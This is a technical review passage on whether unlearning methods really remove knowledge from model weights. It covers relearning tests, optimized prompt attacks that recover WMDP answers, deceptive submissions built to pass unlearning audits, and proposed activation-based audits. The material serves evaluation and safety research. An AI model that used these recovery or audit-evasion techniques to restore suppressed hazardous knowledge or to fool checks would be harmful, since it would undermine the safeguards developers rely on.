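Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, get around this by splitting the forgotten facts into two groups, $T$ and $V$. They train the unlearned model on $T$ and test it on $V$. An unlearning method that only hides facts tends to hide them all in the same way, so training on $T$ can undo the hiding for $V$ too. In the hospital example, training the zeroed output head on patient B's record restored the answer for patient C.

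They count a fact as removed only if the unlearned weights contain no information about the answer, as in the hospital model that kept only identities. If $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method, this means

$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0.$$

High accuracy on $V$ shows that this quantity is well above zero, provided that $T$ doesn't give the answers away.

### Why the facts must be independent

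Suppose a model has lost the birth years of 80 people, 40 in $T$ and 40 in $V$. Twenty of the people in $V$ have a twin in $T$, and the model still knows who is whose twin. After training on $T$, it can work out those 20 years. On a four-choice test it also guesses about five of the other 20 correctly, for a score of about 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. If nobody in $V$ were related to anyone in $T$, the same model would score about 25%. A tester who overlooked the twins would wrongly conclude that much of the knowledge had survived.

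Real benchmarks have this problem. WMDP includes two questions about the purpose of the same file in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Deeb and Roger therefore filtered its biology and cybersecurity questions aggressively and kept only 785 of 3,260. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Example | Source of the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 | Pretraining |
| MMLU, split by subject area | The moving-coil circuit of a dynamometer wattmeter should have high resistance | Pretraining |
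| WMDP-Deduped | Linux's seccomp mode restricts the system calls a process can make | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Aidan Li was born in 1965 | Fine-tuning |

In each case, $T$ had 628 facts and $V$ had 157. The main model was Llama 3 8B, and the unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on random wrong answers. Unlearning used plain sentences, but the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions, because unlearning should remove a fact and not just one way of stating it. The researchers set the strength of each method so that accuracy on other tasks fell by no more than 5%.

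The *recovery rate* is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For the three pretraining datasets, it was at least 88% with every method. Weakening the retain term did not help much. On the Years dataset, retraining still recovered most of the dates even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on other tasks fell to 25%.

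The recovery rate includes correct answers that come from guessing. If the original model scored 65% and the unlearned one 57.2%, the rate would be 88%. Random guessing would score 25%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the rate to about 80%, which is still far from removal.

### The repeated names

Deeb and Roger at first reported that retraining recovered the birthdays as well. A reviewer for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, then asked about duplicate names, and it turned out that a few names appeared more than once in the dataset with different birthdays. When Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates with unique names and ran the experiment again, the recovery rate fell below 35% after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, but stayed high after RMU. The results on the three pretraining datasets still held.

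It isn't obvious why a few duplicates made such a difference. If $T$ gives one birth year for a name and $V$ gives another, training on $T$ teaches the wrong answer for $V$. Deeb and Roger don't explain the effect in their note on the error.

As a control, Deeb and Roger also retrained a copy of Llama 3 that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best score on $V$ was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing, but picking the best of several noisy scores could easily explain the difference. If the original model remembered nearly all the birthdays, the new result of a recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy below about 35%, which is not far from the control's score.

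The test might also have failed because it cannot find hidden birthdays. To check, the researchers built a model with birthdays they knew were hidden. They froze the upper half of the layers while the model learned the dates, then froze the lower half while it unlearned some of them, so the lower layers still held all the dates. They also made the model keep other people's birthdays, so the forgotten dates had to be hidden separately for each person. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining on $T$. The test can therefore detect birthdays hidden in this way, so its failure on the repaired dataset is more informative.

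### Facts from fine-tuning and facts from pretraining

The model learned the birthdays in a short extra round of training, unlike the other facts. The birthdays are also random, so nothing else the model knows depends on them. Either difference could make them easier to remove. Randomness alone seems a weak explanation, since the exact year of an event is also fairly isolated, and retraining recovered those years. A cleaner experiment would mix random birthdays into the pretraining data and then try to unlearn them.

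Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned knowledge with knowledge the model already had, using models that answer questions about pictures. They paired real faces with synthetic identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones that they had taught the model by fine-tuning. When they applied the unlearning method NPO with identical settings, performance on the fine-tuned items collapsed within the first pass through the data, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly.

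They also give a theoretical reason. A developer can undo fine-tuning at no cost to other knowledge by going back to the weights from before it. No such earlier model exists for pretraining knowledge. If the score on the target has to fall by $\gamma$, then under their assumptions the score on other concepts falls by at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K},$$

where $K$, $\mu$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants. This is positive only if $\gamma > 2K\varepsilon_0/\mu$, so the argument concerns substantial forgetting and not a slight drop. It also shows only that a cheap way to forget fine-tuned facts exists, not that NPO finds it. The experiments measured outputs, so the quick collapse might be quick suppression.

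Ordinary forgetting shows a similar pattern. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on chemistry text. Among 50,000 instruction examples, the model forgot least about those it could already predict well at the end of pretraining. In separate experiments, mixing such examples into the pretraining data helped the model retain them, which suggests that the timing of exposure matters.

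This is a problem for benchmarks such as TOFU and MUSE, because the facts they add by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove. Deeb and Roger recommend also testing on knowledge learned in pretraining.

### Tests that may teach the answers

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues argue that an unlearning test can give a model the information that the test is meant to detect. The team included researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

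Feng and colleagues first turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each invented author, and fine-tuned the small model Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it could not have already known any of the answers, but its accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly. They attribute this to accidental patterns shared across the benchmark. The rise may also have come partly from having the same invented authors in both sets of questions, because a random sample of 500 would include at least one question on roughly 94% of them. Either way, a model that had never learned the answers would appear to recover them in a relearning test on these questions.

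Prompts can carry information too. In an earlier attack on an unlearned model, researchers put 100 optimized tokens before each WMDP biology question and raised accuracy to nearly 55%. Specifying one of four options takes two bits, so Feng and colleagues estimate that 55% of the 1,300 answers contain about 1,430 bits. With a vocabulary of 32,000, 100 tokens can encode $100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$ bits. In principle, they could encode every answer the model got right.

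It is unclear whether the string added knowledge to the model, because the attackers had optimized it on fewer than ten questions, which gave it no obvious source for the other answers. To show that a prompt can add knowledge, Feng and colleagues overtrained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the biology questions and optimized a string on that copy, using seven of them. Adding the string before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. That is about 180 more correct answers, and the seven questions could directly explain only seven of them. The string might have picked up the rest from the overtrained copy, which knew them. But the original model had not unlearned anything, so the string may just have helped it use biology it already knew. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

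Some recoveries of accuracy after unlearning are very hard to explain as the fine-tuning data teaching the model the answers again. Feng and colleagues cite a model whose biology accuracy was 64.4% before unlearning, 29.9% after RMU, and 62.4% after fine-tuning on five samples from the retain set. Those five harmless samples cannot contain hundreds of answers about hazardous biology.

Their other complaint is that the result depends on the task. A tester can get a model's answer to a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D or by reading the answer it writes. With an optimized string, the unlearned model scored 53.9% by letter and 26.3% by written answer. Fine-tuning likewise restored letter accuracy but not accuracy based on the probability of the answer text, especially after NPO. Relearning also needed fewer examples when they were in the same format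 as the unlearning data, so a tester who doesn't know how a developer unlearned a fact may underestimate what remains.

Even the ranking of methods can change with the criterion for a right answer. Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest added string that would make a model answer correctly, and counted how often a short one was enough. When the model only had to prefer the right letter to the other three, RMU and NPO reduced this success rate slightly. When the letter had to beat every other token in the vocabulary, both reduced it greatly. When the model had to write the answer out, RMU reduced the rate but NPO raised it above the original model's.

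Feng and colleagues propose two principles. *Minimal information injection* means that a test should add as little information to the model as possible, and *downstream task awareness* means that it should cover the ways people will actually use the model. They want researchers to state an "injection budget" for each attack and to report leakage in several formats. They also suggest tests for memorized text as a high bar, because finding such text after unlearning is strong evidence of failure, though not finding it shows little about whether unlearning worked.

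### A model that never learned the facts

The control that separates recovery from new learning is a model that never learned the facts in $V$ but receives exactly the same retraining. Whatever it scores on $V$ comes from guessing, from patterns in the questions, or from $T$. If $A$ stands for accuracy on $V$ after retraining, a tester can compute

$$\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{never}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{never}}}.$$

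The unlearned model's accuracy is 57%, the never-trained model's is 31% and the original's is 96%, which gives a result of 40%. Dividing 57 by 96 would have given 59%.

Deeb and Roger could run this control for the birthdays because they had added those facts themselves. For facts learned in pretraining, they had to rely on choosing facts that were independent of each other. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered data, and these could provide the control for hazardous biology if a tester applied unlearning to their unfiltered counterpart and then retrained both.

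Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, studied ordinary forgetting with an unusually careful control. Copies of a small language model learned invented facts, each linking a name to an answer. A control copy trained on the same names and answers equally often, but they were never linked. All copies then trained on about 3,000 new facts until they had forgotten much of what they had learned. When Zhou taught them the original facts, copies learned the ones they had learned before faster. In the early steps, the log-odds of the right answer rose by 0.177 more than in the control, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 1.19. Relearning took about 18% fewer updates than learning entirely new facts.

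To check that practice with a question was not enough to produce the advantage, Zhou taught another copy a wrong answer to it, and that copy did no better than the control. Forgetting was only partial, and the copy that had learned the facts still had a head start when relearning began, but its advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for the head start. An effect of this size would not be detectable without a matched control.

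A tester can't calculate the control from the trained model and the forget set alone. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, give the example of a simple learner that stores only the leftmost positive point in its data. The datasets {3, 5, 9} and {3, 8, 9} both produce a model that stores 3. Retraining without 3 gives 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second, and nothing in the original model shows which is right.

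Fine-tuning can also raise scores by repairing a damaged model, as the mathematics training probably did in one of the WMDP tests. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports another case. Testers should therefore also measure accuracy on unrelated questions before and after fine-tuning.

### What to retrain on

Relearning can work even with text that doesn't contain the forgotten facts. In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) unlearned facts about Harry Potter and then fine-tuned the model on three kinds of text. They measured the word overlap between its answers and the original model's. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the overlap was 0.29. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.49 with a description of Harry and to 0.35 with general text about wizards and magic, but left it at 0.29 with meaningless filler. They concluded that more relevant text restores more of the forgotten knowledge.

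Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. The three texts had different lengths, so a single pass through each gave the model a different number of updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training. When they equalized the number of updates and took the best score at any step, most of the advantage disappeared, and on Harry Potter even the filler worked about as well. However, taking the best score favours erratic training runs, and word overlap can rise just because a damaged model has begun to write normal sentences.

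Their own experiment on TOFU is more convincing because it counts only exact names. The model unlearned everything about ten authors, and the test asked for an author's full name, given details such as a place and date of birth. One retraining set had other questions about the same authors, and another had similarly worded questions about different authors. At one stage of gradient-ascent unlearning, retraining on the first set restored none of the names even after many updates, although the set contained those names. Retraining on the second set restored them after a few updates. Rewriting the forget set in varied sentence forms before unlearning made this kind of recovery much weaker.

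The outcome of a relearning test therefore depends heavily on the wording of the retraining text. Deeb and Roger's design handles this well because $T$ and $V$ have the same form. A tester who retrained only on related articles might have missed the knowledge.

### Benchmarks that keep the questions apart

Most benchmarks contain questions about the forget set and unrelated questions about the retain set. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) found this structure in 82% of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and showed that a method can do well just by detecting which set a question is about.

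One test combined two TOFU questions, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A model retrained without the forgotten author invented an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused both. A system that uses a classifier to spot forbidden questions answered both correctly, including the one it was supposed to have forgotten.

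Thaker and colleagues also replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in WMDP's biology texts. The correct option remained, and the original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better than before. After RMU, accuracy fell by about 28 points, to nearly the level of guessing. This fits RMU's sensitivity to keywords, since a single term from the unlearned topic can be enough to disrupt how the model processes an unrelated question, such as one about algebra.

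BLUR confirmed the weakness for RMU but not for gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB, which handled inserted terms well. On joined questions, all the methods Hu and colleagues tested gave worse answers to the retained half. For Harry Potter, the overlap with the original model's answers fell to half or less. Some of that drop may not come from unlearning, because any model has less room for each answer when it has to give two. Hu and colleagues don't report the original model's overlap on joined questions, which would show how much of the drop this explains.

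A good score on an unlearning test does not show that a model's weights have changed. Thaker and colleagues left a model's weights unchanged and added a filter that replaced any reply with a refusal if the question or answer contained the name of an author the model was meant to forget. The filter blocked at least 99.7% of the TOFU questions it should have blocked and none of the others.

Testing a method on its training sentences has a similar effect. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examines models whose scores matched a retrained reference on the phrasings used in training. On new paraphrases, their loss on the forgotten facts averaged 2.82 nats below that of a model that had never learned them, so they had retained much of the material. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) likewise finds that models that seem to forget a topic on an older benchmark's questions can fail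 completely at forgetting it on a broader set.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

If old weights keep hidden knowledge, a developer could start again with new ones through *distillation*, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to test whether the right outputs are enough for unlearning.

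The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and a reference model on English alone. Korean was the ability to be forgotten. They then trained two students to imitate the reference, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students matched the reference's outputs almost perfectly, on Korean as well as English. When the researchers then trained the reference and both students on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual weights learned it quickly, while the one that had started from random weights took about as long as the reference. A parallel experiment, in which the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, had the same outcome.

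This is strong evidence that a model's outputs can't prove that unlearning removed the targeted knowledge. The two students behaved alike before relearning, and only their starting weights differed. The comparison also works for a skill such as reading Korean, which a tester can't divide into independent facts as Deeb and Roger's method requires.

Developers usually have no such reference to imitate, so Lee and colleagues next used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. Students that started from random weights relearned the removed ability much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Better teachers produced more resistant students. In arithmetic, the student of an RMU model was less resistant than the student of a model trained toward uniform guesses on forbidden material. The RMU teacher had 62% accuracy on the skills to keep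 and 6.8% on those to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the other teacher.

Training a student from random weights costs nearly as much as training a new model. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned weights instead of discarding them, then repairs the model by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy. With $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a noise value of 0.3, a weight of 0.5 becomes $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.06 \times 0.3 = 0.218$. A higher $\alpha$ slowed relearning but also lengthened the repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires classifying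 all of it.

Results on a realistic model were weaker. When Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B on WMDP with $\alpha = 0.25$, it slowed relearning but lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability. The researchers blame too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as was used in pretraining. Developers who already distil large models into smaller ones to save money could add an unlearning step first at little extra cost.

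### Relearning compared with matching representations

Relearning can expose knowledge that a match between hidden states would miss, because fine-tuning also changes the layers below the one where the states match. A relearning test can also cover hundreds of facts at once, while a match covers only the inputs that share a hidden state.

A failed relearning test is weaker evidence than an exact match because it shows only that particular attempts failed. Deeb and Roger tried their test on a model that other researchers had trained to resist fine-tuning. Some settings recovered little, but a wide search over learning rates and training lengths recovered as much as fine-tuning the original model did. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a more promising result. After its method had removed answers to 20 questions about Salem, retraining on two, five or ten of them restored at most one of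 the others. That rules out easy recovery with small samples, but not with a set as large as the 628 facts Deeb and Roger used.

Some ways of hiding knowledge could defeat the relearning test however long the retraining lasts. Suppose the lower layers of a model store everyone's true birth year and the upper layers add three to each. Retraining on a few people would teach the model to stop adding three, which would restore everyone else's year too. Now suppose the upper layers add a different number for each person, say 3 for Aidan Li and −5 for Alla Nelles. Retraining on Aidan's year would correct his number but need not affect hers. The model could fail on every held-out birthday while its lower layers still stored them all. A probe trained on the hidden states in those layers for Aidan and other people could read off Alla's year.

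## Tests that track which inputs a model treats as similar

Exact matches between hidden states are very rare in language models, so a usable test has to compare inputs more loosely. One way is to find which inputs lie closest to each other inside a model and check whether those neighbours change when the model unlearns. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) based Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), an audit for image classifiers, partly on this idea. RUV examines hidden states because a company can pass an output-based audit without changing any of them. Zhou, Zhu and Liu built two such deceptions, which passed about 97% of the time.

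### Nearest neighbours before and after unlearning

The auditor runs a fixed collection of reference pictures through the original network and the unlearned one. For a picture $x$, let $N^{\text{before}}(x)$ be the $k$ reference pictures whose hidden states point in the most similar direction to that of $x$ in the original network, and let $N^{\text{after}}(x)$ be the same for the unlearned network. The neighbourhood score is one minus the overlap between the two sets:

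$$s(x) = 1 - \frac{|N^{\text{before}}(x) \cap N^{\text{after}}(x)|}{|N^{\text{before}}(x) \cup N^{\text{after}}(x)|}.$$

Suppose the five nearest neighbours of a truck photograph are A, B, C, D and E before unlearning, and A, B, C, F and G afterward. The two sets contain seven different pictures in total and share three of them, so the score is $1 - 3/7 \approx 0.57$. It would be 0 if all the neighbours had stayed the same and 1 if all had changed. Like CKA, the score doesn't change when all the hidden states are rotated together.

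RUV combines this score with three others. The table gives the accuracy of each score alone and of all four together, for requests to delete a whole class and for requests to delete individual pictures.

| What the score measures | Accuracy, classes | Accuracy, individual pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Which units in the layer are most active | 83.8% | 71.4% |
| How far the hidden state has turned | 87.3% | 78.2% |
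| Which pictures are the nearest neighbours | 91.6% | 84.8% |
| How close the picture is to others with its label, relative to the reference pictures | 89.4% | 70.2% |
| All four | 99.1% | 95.7% |

Any further training changes hidden states, so RUV also scores an equal number of pictures that the network was supposed to keep. If the neighbourhood score averages 0.57 for the forgotten pictures and 0.20 for the retained ones, the gap is 0.37. Without the retained pictures for comparison, accuracy fell to 84.2% for classes and 77.4% for individual pictures.

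Because a gap can also arise by chance, RUV shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" among the pictures many times and recalculates all four gaps after each shuffle. It expresses each real gap in standard deviations above the shuffled average. The audit score is the second largest of the four results, so no single measure can decide the outcome. If the results are 7.4, 4.0, 1.2 and 0.5, the score is 4.0. Each shuffle gets an audit score in the same way, and these scores set the threshold. With 999 shuffles and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th-lowest score.

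Zhou and colleagues tested RUV on three image datasets and six unlearning methods, including retraining from scratch. Its average accuracy was 98.9% for classes and 94.9% for individual images, and it rejected more than 99% of deceptive submissions. An audit on CIFAR-10 took about four seconds.

### Detecting a change is not detecting removal

These accuracies count an audit as correct if it accepts a network on which someone ran an unlearning method, whether or not the method removed anything. RUV accepted 99.0% of the CIFAR-10 networks that had unlearned a class with SalUn. But in Gao and colleagues' tests, a probe recognized the forgotten class much more often after SalUn than in networks never trained on it. The settings may have differed, but on this evidence RUV would accept many networks that still held much of the information about the class.

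The permutation test can only reject the hypothesis that unlearning affected the forgotten and retained pictures in the same way. An edit would also pass if it gave every forgotten picture a new hidden state but left all the information about the picture readable. RMU comes close to doing this in language models, since suppressing the vector it adds restores many of the answers.

Zhou and colleagues tested one change that preserves knowledge: training the original network for ten more epochs on the pictures it was supposed to forget, with the correct labels. RUV rejected the result 96.8% of the time for classes and 92.9% for individual pictures. This is a fairly easy case because the original network had probably already fitted those pictures almost perfectly, so more training would hardly change their hidden states.

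RUV may also accept incomplete unlearning. When the researchers retrained a network and left out only 75% of the pictures it should have forgotten, RUV accepted it 84.2% of the time when the task was to forget classes and 64.7% of the time when it was to forget individual pictures. When they left out only 25%, RUV accepted it less than 7% of the time in both cases.

A developer can also create an audit signal deliberately. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) defines auditability as how well a statistic computed from the original and unlearned models separates the forget set from the retain set. It adds a training objective that widens this separation after unlearning and a second component that hides it from ordinary users. The signal may help show a customer that the developer acted on a request, but its size reflects the added training as well as the unlearning.

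The direction of the change is more informative than its size. *SMI* (2026) treats the features of the forget set as a mixture of two kinds, those typical of training data and those typical of data the model never saw, and estimates the proportions. Successful unlearning should increase the proportion of the second kind. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) compares hidden states before and after unlearning. It separates information about the forgotten data found only in the original states from information found in both, and counts the shared part as residual knowledge. But the states of a model never trained on that data would also share some information with the original's, such as the wording of the prompt, so the shared part also needs a reference for comparison.

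### Measuring with and without a retrained model

Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, offer one measure that uses a retrained model and another that doesn't. The first, $M_2$, compares each record's hidden state just below the output in the unlearned and retrained models:

$$M_2 = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in F}\,\cos\!\big(h^{\text{unl}}(x), h^{\text{ret}}(x)\big) - \operatorname*{median}_{x \in R}\,\cos\!\big(h^{\text{unl}}(x), h^{\text{ret}}(x)\big).$$

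A negative value means the two models agree less on forgotten records than on retained ones. Cosines between models are meaningful only if the models use the same coordinates, so Cosma and Finke start the original and retrained models from the same random weights.

They trained small networks on ten collections of tabular data, such as census and bank records, then applied four unlearning methods to 1%, 5% or 10% of the records. On average, all four methods passed the usual output tests. $M_2$ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and share of deleted records, and statistically significant in 10 of them. The differences were tiny, between −0.0008 and −0.0047 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

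Much of this result may come from subtracting a median from a mean. Suppose three retained records have similarities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95. Their median is 0.99 and their mean is about 0.977. If three forgotten records had the same similarities, $M_2$ would be about −0.013 rather than zero. When Cosma and Finke used the mean for both groups, only 3 of the 12 combinations remained significant and 5 changed sign. They defend the median by showing that $M_2$ was centred close to zero for pairs of retrained networks. But those pairs started from different random weights, so their similarities may have been less skewed than in the main experiment.

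$M_2$ also depends on the batch size used in training. The main experiment used all the data at every step. With small batches, which are normal in practice, $M_2$ became positive for three of the four methods. Cosma and Finke conclude that random batch order disrupts the comparison between the paired networks.

Their other measure, $M_4$, needs only the unlearned model and the forgotten and retained records. It computes each forgotten record's similarity to its closest retained record, then ranks that value among the same values for retained records. If 94 of 100 retained records have a closest neighbour no more similar than the forgotten record's, the rank is 0.94. The rank should be about 0.5 if the forgotten record is as similar to its closest neighbour as a typical retained record is. Cosma and Finke interpret a higher rank as a sign of memorization and a lower one as a sign that unlearning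 has pushed the record too far from the retained ones.

In a network trained only to classify gender from faces, pictures of the people to be forgotten had an average rank of 0.94 when they made up 1% of the data. None of the unlearning methods brought the rank back to 0.5. Gradient ascent and further training on the other people left it between 0.70 and 0.91 across the three deletion sizes, while SCRUB overshot to 0.24 at 1%.

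But 0.5 may be the wrong target, because retrained networks in the tabular experiments had much the same ranks as unlearned ones within each dataset, even where those ranks were far from 0.5. Cosma and Finke attribute these deviations to the shape of the data. Any network may similarly treat some people's photographs as similar to many other faces, so the rank of 0.94 needs to be compared with the rank of the same faces in a network that never trained on them.

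Unlearning can also make records distinguishable when they weren't before. In ResNet-18 networks trained on three image datasets, the ranks were close to 0.5 before unlearning. Afterward, they ranged from 0.03 to 0.16 with NegGrad+ and from 0.11 to 0.37 with SCRUB.

### Small changes to a forgotten input

Another group of tests changes the forgotten input slightly and looks at what the model does with the result. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, deleted half the pictures of one class from image classifiers. They then added a little random noise to each deleted picture and compared how often the unlearned and retrained networks still named its class. With $x'$ for a noisy copy and $y$ for the correct class, they define

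$$r(x) = \frac{\Pr[\text{unlearned network answers } y \text{ for } x']}{\Pr[\text{retrained network answers } y \text{ for } x']}.$$

If the unlearned network recognizes 90 of 100 noisy copies and the retrained one recognizes 75, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio above 1 indicates what Hsu and colleagues call *residual knowledge*. On CIFAR-10, over 7% of the forgotten pictures showed it at a noise level of about 0.03. Two retrained networks would also disagree on some noisy copies, so this result is hard to judge without the same figure for a second retrained network.

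The average ratio differs between unlearning methods. Networks that only continued training on the retained pictures had ratios about as high as the original network's. Networks unlearned with gradient ascent or SSD had ratios below 1 even without noise, which suggests over-unlearning. Hsu and colleagues' own method, RURK, also raises the loss on noisy copies of the forgotten pictures. It lowered the ratio more than similar methods did at larger noise levels.

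Hsu and colleagues prove that some disagreement near forgotten pictures is inevitable, even when unlearning meets the approximate definition with small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The proof assumes that the two networks agree on at most half of all possible inputs. The probability of disagreement it guarantees is at most $2\delta/(1-e^{-\varepsilon})$, which is about 0.003% when $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence of a practical problem than the theorem.

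For text, *REMIND* (Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson, 2025) measures a model's loss on a sentence and on variants of it. In each variant, every token has a 30% chance of being replaced by one of the 20 tokens with the most similar vectors. A small classifier trained on labelled examples then uses 14 summary numbers, such as the average loss and how much the losses vary, to predict whether the model has retained the text, unlearned it, or never been trained on it. Unlearned texts typically had flatter losses, meaning that replacing a few tokens made little difference.

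Cohen and colleagues report an average AUC of about 83% (50% is chance) for telling the three groups apart, and 74% when they rephrased the texts. The results varied widely between benchmarks. The AUC for separating forgotten texts from all others was over 94% for a Llama-3-8B model that had unlearned WMDP material with RMU. With SimNPO, it was 54% to 58% when Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 5% of the TOFU authors, and 57% to 59% on the Harry Potter books.

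The WMDP results may partly reflect differences between the texts themselves. WMDP has no set of comparable unseen texts, so the researchers used its test set instead. Running the classifier on the model before unlearning would show how well the classifier can already separate the groups.

Cohen and colleagues interpret the flat losses as traces of memorization, but scrambling a topic would explain them equally well, since changing a few words should have little effect on the loss once RMU has merged the hidden states. A model never trained on the forgotten texts would treat them like other unseen texts. REMIND can therefore show that a model differs from one never trained on those texts, but a flat loss doesn't show that the model still has the facts.

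### A proposed test with matched pairs

A search of recent preprints found no unlearning audit based on exact or near-exact matches between hidden states, though one may exist elsewhere. Nobody appears to have tested the following proposed design as a whole. It measures how differently a model treats true and false statements, then compares that difference with the one in a model that never learned the facts.

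Deeb and Roger's random birthdays would suit a first trial, because the facts are independent and a never-trained reference is cheap to make. The test would need three models with the same base: the original, which learned the birthdays; the unlearned one; and the reference. For each person, a tester would write one true sentence and two false ones that differ only in the year:

- Aidan Li was born in 1965.
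- Aidan Li was born in 1971.
- Aidan Li was born in 1958.

The sentences must have the same number of tokens. Each year should also appear equally often in true sentences about some people and false sentences about others, so that the year alone doesn't indicate whether a sentence is true.

With $t$ for a true sentence and $f$ and $f'$ for the two false ones, the separation at layer $\ell$ is

$$S_\ell = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\,\lVert h_\ell(t) - h_\ell(f)\rVert}{\operatorname{mean}\,\lVert h_\ell(f) - h_\ell(f')\rVert}.$$

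The denominator is the wording control, which measures how much the hidden state changes when the year changes but the sentence stays false. The never-trained model has no information about which year is true, so its ratio should be close to 1. If the ratio at some layer is 1.6 in the original model, 1.3 in the unlearned model and 1.0 in the never-trained model, the fraction of the original separation that remains is $(1.3 - 1.0)/(1.6 - 1.0)$, or half.

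In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) compare how hidden states move when an edit preserves a sentence's meaning and when it changes the meaning. They then learn directions that respond mainly to edits that change the meaning. Their method could provide further wording controls, such as paraphrases, but it can't replace the false pairs, because changing one wrong year to another also changes the meaning.

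Most language models process text from left to right, so in the sentences above, only the hidden states at the year and after it can differ, whatever the model has learned. The tester should also use sentences that put the year first, such as "1965 is the year in which Aidan Li was born", so that the states at the name can differ too.

RMU could distort the ratio by pushing all the sentences toward one point. Both distances would then be very small, and their ratio would mostly reflect noise. The tester should also report the raw distances and repeat the test on birthdays the model was supposed to keep. The total distance might also hide a small difference between true and false sentences that a probe could still detect when tested on people outside its training set.

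### Swapping hidden states

A difference between two hidden states may have no effect on what the model does. *Activation patching* tests for an effect by copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another and then running the remaining layers. In the proposed test, the tester would add "True or false?" to both sentences in a pair, copy the state at the year from the true sentence into the false one, and see whether the answer moves toward "true". Copying the states at every position would be uninformative, because the model would then reproduce its answer to the true sentence.

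In the never-trained model, a swap should not move the answer toward the truth on average. If it does so in the unlearned model, the model still uses some knowledge of the birthday. If it doesn't, the knowledge may still be there, because unlearning may have disabled the layers that turn it into an answer.

The tester could avoid this problem by passing the unlearned model's hidden states to the upper layers of the original. Suppose the original model gives the correct year a probability of 80% with its own states at layer 15, 65% with the unlearned model's states, and 20% with the reference's. The unlearned model's states then preserve $(65 - 20)/(80 - 20)$, or 75%, of the original states' advantage over the reference's. The tester needs the reference for comparison. When Jang and colleagues restored a deleted image class by steering with the original network's features, the same procedure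 also worked on a network fine-tuned without that class.

The closest published test is the Unlearning Depth Score, from Lee, Kim and Jo's *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026). It uses a model trained only on the retain set to find the layers that encode the knowledge to be unlearned, then measures how much of that knowledge the unlearned model has lost in those layers, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was the most faithful and robust of 20 measures compared on 150 unlearned models. The matched-pair test would also need to find these layers first, because a layer can't show any loss if the original model separates true from false there no better than the retain-only model does.

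Another approach is to translate a hidden state directly into words. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) does this with a linear approximation of the later layers. It uses questions that involve a forgotten person or thing but don't contain the answer. This method can find an association without needing a false statement for comparison, but the translation may be less accurate after unlearning has changed the hidden states.

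### What 300 pairs can rule out

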